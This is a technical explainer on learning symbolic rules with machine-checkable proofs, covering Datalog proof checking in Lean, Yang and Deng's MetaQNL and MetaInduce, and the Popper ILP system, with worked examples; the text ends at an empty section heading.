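# Learning Symbolic Rules That Produce Machine-Checkable Proofs, and the Case for Auditable Reasoning

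## What are learned rules, and how does a machine check a proof made with them?

In logic and computer science, a rule is an if-then statement with variables, such as "If X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z." Because this rule uses variables rather than the names of particular people, it applies to every family. Programmers have long written such rules by hand, but a rule learner is a program that finds them from examples. It can then answer a new question by applying its rules to known facts, step by step, and the record of those steps is a proof that a second, much simpler program can check. Finding general rules from examples is called rule induction, which is unrelated to mathematical induction. The field that studies it for rules in logical notation is inductive logic programming (ILP).

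### Facts, rules and one derivation

Take a family of three people, with two facts:

```
parent(ann, bob)
parent(bob, carl)
```

and one rule:

```
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z)
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma between the two statements means "and". The rule's conclusion is on the left and its premises are on the right. Lowercase words name people or relations, and capital letters are variables. A fact contains no variables, and a proof may start from it.

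A substitution replaces each variable by a particular name, and by the same name wherever that variable occurs. Putting ann for X, bob for Y and carl for Z turns the rule into one of its instances: ann is a grandparent of carl if ann is a parent of bob and bob is a parent of carl. Both premises are among the facts, so the conclusion follows. The whole derivation, drawn as a graph, looks like this:

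```
parent(ann, bob)      parent(bob, carl)
            \            /
    grandparent rule, with X = ann, Y = bob, Z = carl
                  |
         grandparent(ann, carl)
```

Longer proofs have the same structure with more layers, because any conclusion can be a premise in a later step. *Learning Symbolic Rules for Reasoning in Quasi-Natural Language* (Yang and Deng, 2021) defines a proof as a graph whose nodes are statements and rule instances. Arrows run from premises to the rule instance that uses them, and from the rule instance to its conclusion. No path of arrows returns to its starting point. The paper's rules consist of English words and variables, but the definition is the same as for rules written in logical symbols.

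The family example is in Datalog, a deliberately simple rule language. Its relations hold between plain names, not structures such as lists, and every variable in a conclusion must also occur in a premise. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) explains that these restrictions make Datalog less expressive but decidable, meaning that a program can always work out whether a statement follows from a finite set of Datalog facts and rules. Richer rule languages with function symbols lack that guarantee.

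### What the checker does

A checker receives the facts, the rules and a finished proof, and accepts or rejects the proof. Tantow, Gerlach and colleagues built one for Datalog in *Verifying Datalog Reasoning with Lean*. Its procedure is short enough to follow by hand on the family graph.

The two statements at the top have nothing above them, so the checker looks them up among the facts and finds both. Next is grandparent(ann, carl), which rests on two premises. The checker searches the stated set for a rule with the relations grandparent, parent, parent, in that order, and finds one. To build the substitution, it first matches the conclusions, which gives X = ann and Z = carl. Matching the first premise confirms X = ann and adds Y = bob. The second premise requires Y = bob and Z = carl, which agrees with the values already found, so the step passes.

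Suppose someone changes the second premise to parent(dan, carl), and that this is also a fact in the database. The proof now reads: ann is a parent of bob, dan is a parent of carl, therefore ann is a grandparent of carl. Both premises are on record and the conclusion is correct, but the checker rejects the proof at the second premise. The rule needs Y to be dan there, but Y is already bob, and no substitution can make it both. In a similar test, Tantow and colleagues added a superfluous third premise to a step that used a two-premise rule, and their checker returned a "no match" error identifying that step.

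If the checker only matched each step to a rule, it would accept circular proofs. For example, the rule that X is married to Y if Y is married to X lets us derive "dan is married to ann" from "ann is married to dan", and then derive "ann is married to dan" from that. Both steps follow the rule, but no other fact supports either statement. The checker therefore traces the premises back from every statement, records the path, and reports a cycle if it reaches a statement already on that path. This search is unnecessary if the proof is a numbered list in which each line may cite only earlier lines, because that format rules out circular proofs.

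Tantow and colleagues wrote this program in Lean, a language for writing both programs and mathematical proofs about them. They proved in Lean that the program accepts a proof tree exactly when the tree is valid, meaning that each step follows by the stated rules from facts or from earlier steps. They also proved that a statement has a valid proof exactly when it holds in every possible situation in which the facts hold and the rules are obeyed. Logicians call this relation entailment and write it ⊨. For Datalog, then, a statement has a proof the checker accepts exactly when the facts and rules entail it. A later section discusses how far checkers in general can be trusted.

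This design is called the de Bruijn criterion. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, describes it as storing the full low-level proof so that an independent program can check it later. He quotes Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk, who point out that the proof may run to megabytes while the verifying program stays small. In their *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, the human provides the proofs and the machine checks them. With rule learners, a machine does both jobs, so the independence of the two programs matters more. *Rózsa* (2026), a recent system for proving equations, checks its proofs twice. It records its search as a graph, runs a local check for missing premises, cycles and steps that do not fit, and then passes the final proof to Lean. Lean can check Datalog proofs too. *A Shallow Embedding of Datalog in Lean* (2026) translates facts and rules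 into Lean definitions, so that a derivation becomes a Lean proof.

### Why checking is cheaper than finding

The proof includes the substitution, or at least the statements from which the checker can work it out. A program searching for the proof has to find the substitution itself. In a register of 1,000 people, the grandparent rule has a billion possible instances because it has three variables, but the checker only needs to look at the one used in the proof.

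Good search programs avoid most of those billion, but not in every case. *Foundations of Databases and Query Languages* (Krötzsch, 2015) gives the exact bounds for Datalog. If the rules are fixed, the time to answer a question grows at most polynomially with the number of facts. If the rules are also part of the input, the problem is complete for exponential time, so every algorithm takes exponential time on the worst inputs. In languages with function symbols, no program can decide in general whether a proof exists, but a program can still check a finished proof by matching it line by line.

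Checking a proof takes little computation relative to the proof's length, but proofs can be long. Tantow and colleagues timed their checker on a laptop against Nemo, the Datalog engine that had produced the proofs. They stored each proof both as a tree, which repeats a sub-proof wherever it is used, and as a numbered list, which includes it once.

| Task | Nemo derives | Check as tree | Check as numbered list |
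|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 1,000 links, one conclusion | 59 s | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Chain of 100 links, all 5,050 conclusions | under 0.1 s | 2.7 s (53 MB) | 0.1 s (564 KB) |
| Chain of 20 links, each result used twice | under 0.1 s | 16 s (313 MB) | under 0.1 s (12 KB) |
| Medical ontology, 1,000 conclusions | 7.8 s | 0.3 s | 0.2 s |

The comparison in the first row somewhat favors the checker, because Nemo spent those 59 seconds computing everything that follows from the chain, about half a million conclusions, and the checker verified only one of them. In the third row, each result feeds the next step twice, so the tree doubles in size at every link, and checking it takes far longer than deriving the answer did. The numbered list removes this problem. The medical row is probably the best guide to ordinary use, because real proofs are rarely deep. There, the rules and the ontology together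 yielded more than 1.8 million facts, and checking a thousand of the conclusions took a fraction of a second.

### The learning task

So far the grandparent rule was simply there. Writing rules by hand is slow work, and Muggleton (1991), in *Inductive Logic Programming*, the paper that named the field, gave a telling figure for it: the 400 rules of MYCIN, an early program for medical diagnosis, took 100 person-years to develop. A learner has to find the rules itself, from three inputs. Background knowledge B holds the facts and rules it may take for granted. The positive examples E⁺ are statements that should come out true, and the negative examples E⁻ are statements that should not. The task is to find a hypothesis H, a set of rules, such that

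$$\forall e \in E^+:\; B \cup H \models e \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall e \in E^-:\; B \cup H \not\models e .$$

The background knowledge and the hypothesis together entail every positive example and no negative one. Cropper and Dumančić call a hypothesis complete if it meets the first condition and consistent if it meets the second.

Let B be the two parent facts about ann, bob and carl. The one positive example is grandparent(ann, carl), and the negative examples are grandparent(ann, bob) and grandparent(bob, carl). Four candidates then fare as follows:

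| Candidate: grandparent(X, Z) if … | Complete? | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| parent(X, Z) | no | no, it yields both negatives |
| parent(Z, Y), parent(Y, X) | no, it yields only carl as grandparent of ann | yes |
| parent(X, Y), parent(W, Z) | yes | no, anyone with a child becomes grandparent of anyone with a parent |
| parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z) | yes | yes |

The last candidate is complete and consistent, but so is a hypothesis that just repeats the positive example, grandparent(ann, carl). That hypothesis does not generalize to other families. Muggleton noted that many hypotheses can fit the task, in the worst case infinitely many. Choosing among them therefore requires criteria besides the examples, usually a preference for few or short rules and a language bias, which is a set of user-defined restrictions on the form a rule may take.

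Real data also contain errors, so there may be no sensible hypothesis that satisfies both conditions. Most systems instead look for one that covers many positive examples and few negative ones. By default, Aleph, a widely used learner, scores a hypothesis as the number of positive examples it entails minus the number of negative examples it entails.

A learner can learn a rule about a different relation from the one in the examples. Muggleton and De Raedt (1994), in *Inductive Logic Programming*, give the learner the rule that X is Y's grandfather if X is the father of one of Y's parents. They also supply facts about who is whose father or mother, but no definition of a parent. In the examples, henry is the grandfather of john and of alice. The learner can then guess that mothers are parents, which explains both examples. The guess is true but leaves out fathers, and nothing in the examples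 would prompt the learner to add them.

### Where the field came from

*The Origins of Inductive Logic Programming*, by Sammut, traces the idea of learning in logical notation to Ranan Banerji, who proposed predicate logic as a language for learned concepts in 1964. The decisive step came in Edinburgh around 1970. Automatic theorem provers relied on unification, which finds the most general common instance of two expressions, and Robin Popplestone suggested to Gordon Plotkin that the reverse operation might be useful for induction. Plotkin's thesis, *Automatic methods of inductive inference*, showed that any two clauses (roughly, rules) have a least general generalisation, the most specific rule that covers both. The operation is now called anti-unification, and learners still use it. When background knowledge was included, Plotkin's method could guarantee a rule of finite length only if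 that knowledge consisted of plain facts, and even then the computation was intractable. In the 1980s, Ehud Shapiro searched in the opposite direction, starting with rules that were too general and narrowing them. By Muggleton's account, both men's systems were very inefficient and worked only on small problems. Muggleton's own paper combined this earlier work with logic programming and named the field inductive logic programming.

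"Neuro-symbolic" systems combine explicit rules of this kind with neural networks, but in quite different ways. *ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose candidate rules and leaves the testing to Prolog, a logic programming language. A poor proposal wastes time, but Prolog still tests every candidate against the examples. In other designs, the neural network does the reasoning. Neural Logic Machines, which Yang and Deng describe among earlier work, represent relations as arrays of numbers and rules as operations on those arrays, so a checker of the kind described above has no discrete step to match against a rule. A system can therefore be called neuro-symbolic whether or not its answers come with a checkable proof.

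### Validity, truth and faithfulness

An accepted proof guarantees that the conclusion follows from the stated facts and rules, but not that those facts and rules are true. If the register has the wrong father for carl, the proof that ann is carl's grandparent is still valid, but its conclusion may be false.

This matters more for learned rules than for rules written by an expert. Muggleton and De Raedt stress that the statements induction produces are not guaranteed to follow from what the learner was given. Without the two negative examples above, the absurd third candidate in the table fits all the remaining examples. A system that adopted it could prove that ann is the grandparent of her own son, and the checker would accept every step. In practice, users often supply only positive examples and let the system treat everything unlisted as false. That would exclude this rule, but it also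 treats true facts as false wherever the list omits them.

Faithfulness is a separate property: whether the reasoning shown actually determined the answer. This is guaranteed for a program that answers only when it has found a derivation, but not for a network that generates an answer and a proof side by side. Yang and Deng make a related complaint about two earlier systems of this type, which write their proofs as text and expose no set of rules to test them against. Even a valid proof would not show that the network used it to reach the answer. Suppose a network answers "yes" to the question about ann and carl because most questions about grandparents in its training data had that answer, and then prints the derivation from the start of this section. The facts are true, the checker accepts the proof, and the answer is right, but the derivation played no part in producing it. Detecting this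 requires testing the network rather than the proof, for instance by deleting parent(bob, carl) and seeing whether the answer is still "yes".

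## How can a system learn rules stated in English and prove answers with them?

Before a learner can find the grandparent rule, someone has to choose relations such as parent(X, Y) and translate every sentence about the family into them. In 2021, programs were still unreliable at translating ordinary English this way, and Yang and Deng designed a system that doesn't need the translation. Their rule language, MetaQNL (QNL stands for "quasi-natural language"), uses statements made of English words. Their algorithm, MetaInduce, learns these rules from questions and answers. The journal version, published in June 2023, reports tests on two small real-world datasets, up from one in the 2021 version.

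### Sentences, rules and substitutions

A MetaQNL sentence is any non-empty sequence of tokens. A token is a word, a variable such as [X], or a special symbol that marks the structure of a task, such as one that labels a sentence as false. The language attaches no meaning to words, so the tokens "elephant" and "elephants" are as unrelated as "elephant" and "Tuesday".

The premises and the conclusion of a rule are all sentences, with the sign ⊢ before the conclusion. This is Yang and Deng's main example:

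```
the elephant [X];  if something [X] then it [Y]   ⊢   the elephant [Y]
```

Where Datalog substitutes a single name for a variable, MetaQNL allows any non-empty sequence of words, which may itself include variables. With "is strong" for [X] and "likes cats" for [Y], the rule becomes:

```
the elephant is strong;  if something is strong then it likes cats
      ⊢   the elephant likes cats
```

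Yang and Deng call a rule without variables a concrete rule. One rule is more general than another if some substitution turns the first into the second, so the rule with [X] and [Y] is more general than the one about strength and cats. The order of the premises and the names of the variables make no difference.

MetaQNL also differs from Datalog in what counts as a rule. In MetaQNL, "If something is strong then it likes cats" is a fact because it contains no variables. The rule is the general pattern of concluding the second half of an if-sentence from a sentence that matches its first half. From many short texts about animals, a learner should therefore learn patterns of inference, and take the claims about strength and cats from the text it is answering questions about.

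In the paper's two-step proof, the first step needs another rule, roughly "[A] is [B]; [A] is [C]; [B], [C] things are [D] ⊢ [A] is [D]". The second step uses the rule above:

```
the elephant is big    the elephant is tall    big, tall things are strong
              \                 |                 /
                     the elephant is strong       if something is strong
                                    \             then it likes cats
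                                     \              /
                                  the elephant likes cats
```

MetaQNL has no inference rules of its own, so the conclusions that follow from a set of facts depend entirely on the rules that MetaInduce learns. Yang and Deng compare MetaQNL to Metamath, a formal language for mathematics in which each step also consists of choosing a known statement and substituting for its variables.

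### What makes one set of rules better than another

Each training example consists of its own facts and a goal, which is the sentence to prove. In the ILP task described earlier, all examples instead shared one body of background knowledge. The goal should follow from the facts in provable examples but not in unprovable ones.

To discourage a model that just memorizes the data, with one concrete rule per provable example, Yang and Deng charge for every rule. MetaInduce looks for the set of rules M with the lowest loss:

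$$\mathcal{L}(M) = |M| - \lambda^{+}\, N(M, D^{+}) - \lambda^{-}\, N(M, D^{-})$$

Here |M| is the number of rules, and D⁺ and D⁻ are the provable and unprovable training examples. N counts the examples that M gets right, meaning the provable ones it can prove and the unprovable ones it cannot. Each rule adds 1 to the loss, and each provable example that M proves subtracts λ⁺. The user sets the two weights, usually by trying several values on held-out examples. If λ⁺ is below 1, adding a rule that lets M prove only one more example increases the loss.

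This loss ignores rule length, so a forty-word rule adds as much to it as a three-word rule. Yang and Deng note that other measures are possible. *RIMRULE* (2026), a method that learns rules for language models that use software tools, measures a rule's complexity by the number of symbols in its formal version.

Finding the best M is difficult because computing the loss of a single candidate set requires running a prover on every training example, and thirty candidate rules already have about a billion subsets. MetaInduce narrows the choice by collecting rules that occur in actual proofs, generalizing them, and then using a solver to choose among them.

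### The learning loop on four examples

SCAN, one of Yang and Deng's benchmarks, consists of short commands and the actions they stand for. Four pairs are enough to go through the whole loop by hand:

```
jump → JUMP              jump twice → JUMP JUMP
walk → WALK              walk twice → WALK WALK
```

The arrow stands for a special symbol meaning "maps to". No substitution may contain a special symbol, so a variable can never match text that includes parts of both the command and the actions. Each pair is a provable example with no facts, and its goal is the pair itself. There are no unprovable examples.

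The first component is the rule proposer, which supplies concrete rules that might be useful. For SCAN, it combines the training pairs into every possible concrete rule with at most two premises. Four pairs yield 28 of these, leaving out rules that have their own conclusion as a premise. The proposer then discards a rule unless the command in each premise is part of the command in the conclusion. Six rules remain:

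```
c1   ⊢ jump → JUMP
c2   ⊢ walk → WALK
c3   ⊢ jump twice → JUMP JUMP
c4   ⊢ walk twice → WALK WALK
c5   jump → JUMP   ⊢   jump twice → JUMP JUMP
c6   walk → WALK   ⊢   walk twice → WALK WALK
```

The first four have no premises or variables, so they work like facts, but each still counts as a rule in the loss.

Next, a prover tries to derive each goal from the candidates. Forward chaining starts from the facts and applies rules until it derives the goal. Backward chaining starts from the goal, finds a rule with a matching conclusion, and then tries to prove that rule's premises. Yang and Deng used forward chaining for logic puzzles about animals and backward chaining for SCAN. For the goal "jump twice → JUMP JUMP", backward chaining finds c3, which proves the goal directly, and c5, whose premise "jump → JUMP" follows from c1. The prover returns every such path up to a depth limit, because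 the later choice of rules may depend on the alternatives. It searches the same way on unprovable examples, and the final rules should avoid any path it finds there.

So far every rule is about one particular verb. MetaInduce introduces variables by anti-unification, the operation from Plotkin's early work on induction. Where two expressions agree, the result keeps what they share, and where they differ, it has a variable. If the same mismatch occurs again, the same variable takes its place. Applied to c5 and c6, this gives the rule for "twice":

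```
c5   jump → JUMP   ⊢   jump twice → JUMP JUMP
c6   walk → WALK   ⊢   walk twice → WALK WALK
g    [A]  → [B]    ⊢   [A]  twice → [B]  [B]
```

The pair jump/walk appears in both the premise and the conclusion, and becomes [A] each time. JUMP/WALK becomes [B] all three times. If each mismatch got a new variable, the result would be "[A] → [B] ⊢ [C] twice → [D] [E]", which would let any two actions follow from anything.

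Cerna and Kutsia (2023), in *Anti-unification and Generalization*, note that two terms of formal logic always have exactly one least general generalization, apart from the names of the variables. English sentences in MetaQNL can have several. For example, "the elephant" and "the tall elephant" are both instances of "the [X]" and of "[X] elephant", and neither pattern is more general than the other. "The [X] elephant" would be more specific than both, but it does not fit "the elephant" because [X] cannot be empty. Yang and Deng prove that the number of least general generalizations is always finite, since a generalization cannot be longer than either sentence or contain words that they lack. Unification in MetaQNL, however, can have infinitely many solutions. For example, "hello [X]" and "[X] hello" become equal if [X] is "hello", "hello hello", and so on.

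MetaInduce's own procedure compares sentences from the beginning and keeps any first word they share. On the elephant phrases, it would produce "the [X]" but not "[X] elephant". Yang and Deng acknowledge that it does not always return the most specific result, but argue that learning needs only some way to get from concrete rules to general ones. The procedure also anti-unifies the results with each other until no new rule appears. Yang and Deng say this step is the bottleneck that keeps MetaInduce from scaling to millions of examples.

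Anti-unification also produces rules that are far too general. From c1 and c2 it gives "⊢ [A] → [B]", which maps every command to every action. That single rule proves all four pairs. At λ⁺ = 1.28 its loss would be 1 − 5.12 = −4.12, lower than that of any sensible set of rules. SCAN has no unprovable examples, so the loss doesn't penalize the rule for being too general. MetaInduce excludes it by forbidding a variable that occurs only once in a rule from appearing in the conclusion. It also allows at most one such variable per rule and forbids a premise that consists only of such a variable. Yang and Deng criticize the strong syntactic constraints in ILP as hard to get right, but MetaInduce also needs a language bias, though a much weaker one.

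Seven rules are now available: c1 to c6 and the general rule g. The loss of some possible selections is:

| Rules kept | Pairs proved | Loss at λ⁺ = 1.28 | Loss at λ⁺ = 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c1, c2, c3, c4 (one per pair) | 4 | 4 − 5.12 = −1.12 | 4 − 2.56 = 1.44 |
| c1, c2, g | 4 | 3 − 5.12 = −2.12 | 3 − 2.56 = 0.44 |
| c1, g | 2 | 2 − 2.56 = −0.56 | 2 − 1.28 = 0.72 |

At λ⁺ = 1.28, two facts and the general rule have the lowest loss. At λ⁺ = 0.64, proving all four pairs subtracts only 2.56 from the loss, which is less than the three rules add, so the empty model has the lowest loss and the system learns nothing. The break-even point for these four pairs is λ⁺ = 0.75.

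More data would also help. At 0.64, each additional verb requires one more fact, which adds 1 to the loss, and supplies two more pairs, which subtract 1.28. With four verbs, the general model's loss is 5 − 8 × 0.64 = −0.12, so it beats the empty model. On SCAN itself, the learner kept 17 rules at 0.64 and all 20 rules of the underlying grammar at 1.28.

### Choosing the rules with a MAX-SAT solver

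With seven rules, a person can compare all the selections by hand. For larger problems, MetaInduce translates the choice into a maximum satisfiability (MAX-SAT) problem, which has true-or-false variables and conditions on them. The solver must satisfy all the hard conditions. Each soft condition has a weight, and the solver looks for the assignment that minimizes the total weight of the soft conditions it violates.

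MetaInduce uses two groups of variables. In the encoding below, each of r1 to r6 and g is true if the model includes the corresponding rule, and each of c1 to c6 is true if a proof may use the corresponding concrete step.

```
Data consistency (soft, weight 1.28 each)
    c1
    c2
    c3 or (c1 and c5)
    c4 or (c2 and c6)

Model complexity (soft, weight 1 each)
    not r1,  not r2,  not r3,  not r4,  not r5,  not r6,  not g

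Rule instantiation (hard)
    c1 = r1     c2 = r2     c3 = r3     c4 = r4
    c5 = r5 or g
    c6 = r6 or g
```

The data consistency conditions list the proof paths for each example. "Jump twice" has a proof if c3 is available, or if c1 and c5 both are. For an unprovable example, the condition is the negation of such a formula, with weight λ⁻. The model complexity conditions add a penalty of 1 for each rule in the model. The instantiation conditions connect these two groups by making a concrete step available exactly when it is an instance of a rule in the model. A general rule helps here because making g true adds a penalty of 1 but provides both c5 and c6.

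Keeping c1, c2 and g violates three complexity conditions, for a total weight of 3. Keeping one rule per pair violates four. The empty model violates all the data conditions, for a total of 5.12. Each total equals the loss in the table plus 5.12, so the assignment the solver returns is also the selection with the lowest loss.

This equivalence covers only the proof paths that the prover has already found. A new general rule such as g has many instances that nobody proposed, and one of them might prove something it should not. MetaInduce therefore goes through the training data several times (five for the logic puzzles). On each pass, the prover uses the current model along with the proposed rules, so it can find unwanted derivations that the last generalization made possible. The solver can then drop the rule responsible.

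The "twice" rule also applies to phrases that were not in any of the four pairs. Given "turn left → LEFT", it derives "turn left twice → LEFT LEFT", although both training verbs were single words. Neural networks can have trouble with this kind of repetition. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) tested a network trained with Lake and Baroni's method to pick up new instructions from a few examples. The network could not learn a word that meant "repeat n times" when n was outside the range from 2 to 8, and within that range it got worse as n increased. Anti-unification has no such limit, so from two pairs in which a new word repeats an action nine times, it would derive a rule with nine copies of [B]. But it needs a separate rule for each number. MetaInduce learned one rule for "twice" and another for "thrice" from SCAN, and neither would help with a word for "four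 times".

### How much the rule proposer supplies

Yang and Deng describe MetaQNL as almost free of built-in knowledge, which is fair for the rule language, but the rule proposer differs for each task and can contain a good deal of knowledge about it. They tested the system on commands (SCAN and MiniSCAN, a tiny version with invented words), logic puzzles in simple English (RuleTaker), and word forms in Spanish, Swahili and Turkish.

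| Task | Candidates from the proposer | Knowledge they contain |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | all combinations of training pairs with up to two premises, after filtering | the meaning of a command depends on its parts |
| Logic puzzles | the individual steps of proofs that come with the dataset | which premises support which conclusion |
| Word forms | one-step rules from a word's letters to its base form or to a grammatical tag | one step is enough |

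Yang and Deng argue that a proposer alone could not learn rules. It produces only concrete rules, each useful for a single example, and most of them may be wrong. Many are wrong on SCAN, where one candidate derives "jump twice after run twice → RUN RUN JUMP JUMP" from the single premise "run → RUN", which contains no information about jumping.

The loop can remove candidates that have too few premises. For example, "run → RUN ⊢ walk after run → RUN WALK" and the same rule with "look" for "walk" generalize to "run → RUN ⊢ [A] after run → RUN [B]". MetaInduce discards this general rule because each variable occurs only once, in the conclusion. A candidate with too few premises can therefore usually survive only in its concrete form, where one rule explains only one example.

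The logic puzzles do not test this ability, because their candidates come from correct proofs. Those proofs already show which facts belong together in a step, so MetaInduce only has to find where the variables go and which of the resulting rules to keep. To apply the system to ordinary documents, a user would need another source of such steps. Yang and Deng suggest using a neural network to propose them. That would not weaken the proofs, since a checker tests each proof against the final rules, regardless of where the candidates came from.

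The learned rules also show what it costs to treat words as bare symbols. One of the rules from the logic puzzles is:

```
the [A] is [B];  the [A] is [C];
if someone is [C] and [B] then they chase the [D]
      ⊢   the [A] chases the [D]
```

The premise uses "chase" and the conclusion uses "chases", and nothing in MetaQNL connects the two. A conditional that ends in "then they need the cat" therefore requires another rule, with "need" and "needs". A system of this kind would have to learn such a rule for each of the thousands of English verbs, unless it split words into letters or received sentences with the word endings already removed.

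### What a proof guarantees

Yang and Deng claim that their proofs are guaranteed to be correct with respect to the induced rules, and that a program can check this. The guarantee holds because the prover applies only instances of rules in M and gives an answer only when it has a derivation. To check a step, a program performs the substitution and compares two sequences of words. The proof should record the substitution, because a phrase can fit a pattern in several ways. For example, "The tall elephant" matches "[X] [Y]" with either one or two words for [X].

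The words "with respect to the induced rules" are an important limit. Another rule from the logic puzzles states in general form what the elephant example stated for one animal:

```
if something [B] then it [C];  [A] [B]   ⊢   [A] [C]
```

Suppose the facts are "if something is tall then it is strong" and "nobody is tall". With "nobody" for [A], the rule yields "nobody is strong". That does not follow, because people who are not tall may still be strong. The checker accepts the step anyway, because the rule allows any words in place of [A]. A system cannot learn to avoid the rule from a training set that has no sentences of this kind.

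Even correct answers to all the training examples can leave the rules ambiguous. For the word "after", MetaInduce learned from SCAN that if [A] maps to [B] and [C] maps to [D], then "[A] after [C]" maps to [D] [B]. Together with the "twice" rule, this allows two derivations for "jump twice after run twice":

```
(jump twice) after (run twice)     →   RUN RUN JUMP JUMP
(jump twice after run) twice       →   RUN JUMP JUMP RUN JUMP JUMP
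```

The first answer is the one in the dataset. The second is wrong but has a valid proof from the same rules, so for commands like this one, a valid proof doesn't guarantee a correct answer. MetaInduce still answered every SCAN test command correctly, presumably because the prover found the intended proof first.

Both faults are at least visible. Anyone who reads the rule about "something" can try "nobody" in it and add the bad inference to the training data as an unprovable example. Any set of rules that allows the inference then does not get λ⁻ in the loss. A later section discusses whether people actually find such faults by reading proofs and rules.

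### Soft matching

Exact matching makes the guarantee possible, but it also makes the system brittle. Yang and Deng give the example of the rule "the [A] likes cats ⊢ someone likes cats", which does not apply to "an elephant likes cats" because the sentence begins with "an" and the rule with "the". Such differences are common in ordinary text, so a system that requires exact matches would often have no answer.

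Yang and Deng therefore add soft matching. Given a rule and some facts, a soft matcher returns one or more concrete rules, each with a score between 0 and 1. Each concrete rule has the given facts as its premises, but it no longer has to be an instance of the learned rule. The system can combine the step scores into a score for the whole proof.

Their simple version reuses anti-unification, but only when answering questions, so training still requires exact matches. Anti-unifying the fact "an elephant likes cats" with the premise "the [A] likes cats" gives "[A] likes cats". This looser premise fits the fact, so the system concludes that someone likes cats. The system scores rules by how many words match exactly, and an exact match of the whole rule always ranks highest. In the experiments on word forms, the system tried the rules in order of score until one produced a base form. This improved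 the results for Spanish but not for Swahili or Turkish, where the learned rules had many exceptions and looser matching too often applied them wrongly.

The looser rule is not in M, so a checker that tests the proof against M has to reject the proof. A program can still recompute the score, but this only confirms that the system did its arithmetic correctly. *RIMRULE* has the same limitation. It translates its rules and the current task into a fixed set of fields, which removes many differences of wording, and then ranks the rules by similarity. A high rank suggests that a rule is relevant but does not prove that it applies.

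A small change to the elephant sentence shows how little a score can mean. The premise "[A] likes cats" also fits "no elephant likes cats", with "no elephant" for [A], so the system still concludes that someone likes cats. A score that counts matching words is the same for both sentences, because "likes" and "cats" still match the original rule exactly.

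## How do programs search for rules that fit the examples, and what do language models add?

MetaInduce needs a separate proposer for each task to supply its candidate rules. *Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) presents Popper, an ILP system that generates its own hypotheses. Popper tests each hypothesis on the examples and, when one fails, infers which others must also fail. It is named after Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that science advances by refuting hypotheses.

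### Learning from failures

Cropper and Morel's main example is learning to find the last element of a list. The background knowledge includes head(A,B), which means that B is the first element of A, and tail(A,C), which means that C is A without its first element. In reverse(A,C), C is A written backwards. The examples are names, spelled as lists of letters:

```
positive   last([l,a,u,r,a], a)      last([p,e,n,e,l,o,p,e], e)
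negative   last([e,m,m,a], m)        last([j,a,m,e,s], e)
```

Seven of the possible hypotheses are enough to show how the search works:

```
h1   last(A,B) :- head(A,B)
h2   last(A,B) :- head(A,B), empty(A)
h3   last(A,B) :- tail(A,C), head(C,B)
h4   last(A,B) :- reverse(A,C), head(C,B)
h5   last(A,B) :- head(A,B), reverse(A,C), head(C,B)
h6   the rule of h3  and  the rule of h4
h7   the rule of h3  and  last(A,B) :- tail(A,C), tail(C,D), head(D,B)
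```

Popper starts with the shortest rule, h1, which takes the first element to be the last. "Laura" starts with l and "penelope" with p, so h1 covers neither positive example and is too specific. Both h2 and h5 add premises to h1. Adding a premise to a rule cannot give it new conclusions, so h2 and h5 cannot cover these examples either, and Popper removes them without testing them.

Popper next tests h3, which takes the second element to be the last. It covers both positive examples, because the second and last letters are both a in "laura" and both e in "penelope". But it also concludes that the last letter of "emma" is m, which is a negative example, so h3 is too general. Both h6 and h7 contain the rule of h3 plus another one. Adding a rule can't remove a wrong conclusion, so Popper removes these two as well. That leaves h4, which reverses the list and takes the first element. It passes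 on all four examples, so Popper returns it after three tests. The exclusions save at most one test here, that of h2, because Popper tries shorter hypotheses first and would have stopped at h4 anyway, but they save far more in larger spaces.

To find the hypotheses it can remove, Popper only compares the text of the rules. A rule C subsumes a rule D if some substitution θ turns C into a part of D:

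$$C\theta \subseteq D$$

Here each rule is a set made up of its conclusion and premises. Hypothesis A is a generalization of hypothesis B, and B is a specialization of A, if every rule in B is subsumed by some rule in A. A then entails everything that B entails, including B's errors. But a rule can entail another without subsuming it, so Popper doesn't rule out every hypothesis that is bound to fail. It therefore runs some unnecessary tests, but this never makes it miss a solution.

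If a hypothesis covers no positive example, as with h1, Popper can exclude more hypotheses. The rules of h1 and h4 together fit all four examples, but h1's rule contributes nothing, so h4 alone is a smaller solution. Popper therefore skips any hypothesis that includes such a rule, unless the hypothesis's rules depend on each other. For example, a recursive definition of "last" needs a rule for one-element lists. That rule alone covers neither "laura" nor "penelope", but the recursion cannot end without it.

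Popper generates hypotheses with a solver for answer set programming, a language in which the user states conditions and the solver looks for an assignment that meets them all. Each assignment encodes one hypothesis, which Prolog tests, and each failure adds a condition. To measure what these conditions contribute, Cropper and Morel built a version that excludes only the hypothesis that has just failed. In one task, each system had a minute to learn which of 20 buttons a player must press to win a game. The stripped-down version succeeded with up to three winning buttons, and Popper with up to ten, the most they tried. With 200 buttons to choose from, the stripped-down version succeeded with only one winning button, while Popper still succeeded with ten.

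### What an exhaustive search guarantees

Popper tries hypotheses in order of size, measured by the total number of conclusions and premises, and moves to the next size only when no hypotheses of the current size are left. Cropper and Morel prove that if the hypothesis space contains a solution, Popper finds one of the smallest size. If Popper searches the whole space and returns nothing, no set of rules within the given limits fits the examples.

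Those limits are called the language bias. The user declares which relations may occur in conclusions and in premises, and sets a maximum number of variables, premises and rules. If the user allows head and tail but neither reverse nor recursion, Popper can't find a correct definition of "last", however long it searches, because the search space doesn't contain one. Wider limits make it less likely that the correct definition is missing, but they also enlarge the search space, and a later section discusses the drawbacks of that.

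The proof also assumes that every hypothesis finishes running. Datalog programs always do, but programs that work on lists may not, so Popper stops testing them after a time limit. The original system also assumed that the examples had no errors, since a single wrong label can exclude the correct hypothesis. Benterki and colleagues mention a later extension for noisy data. Other work has made the search faster. According to *Symmetry breaking for inductive logic programming* (2025), Popper now also looks for the best combination of smaller programs it has already found. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) removes part of the hypothesis space before the search begins.

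### Language models as proposers

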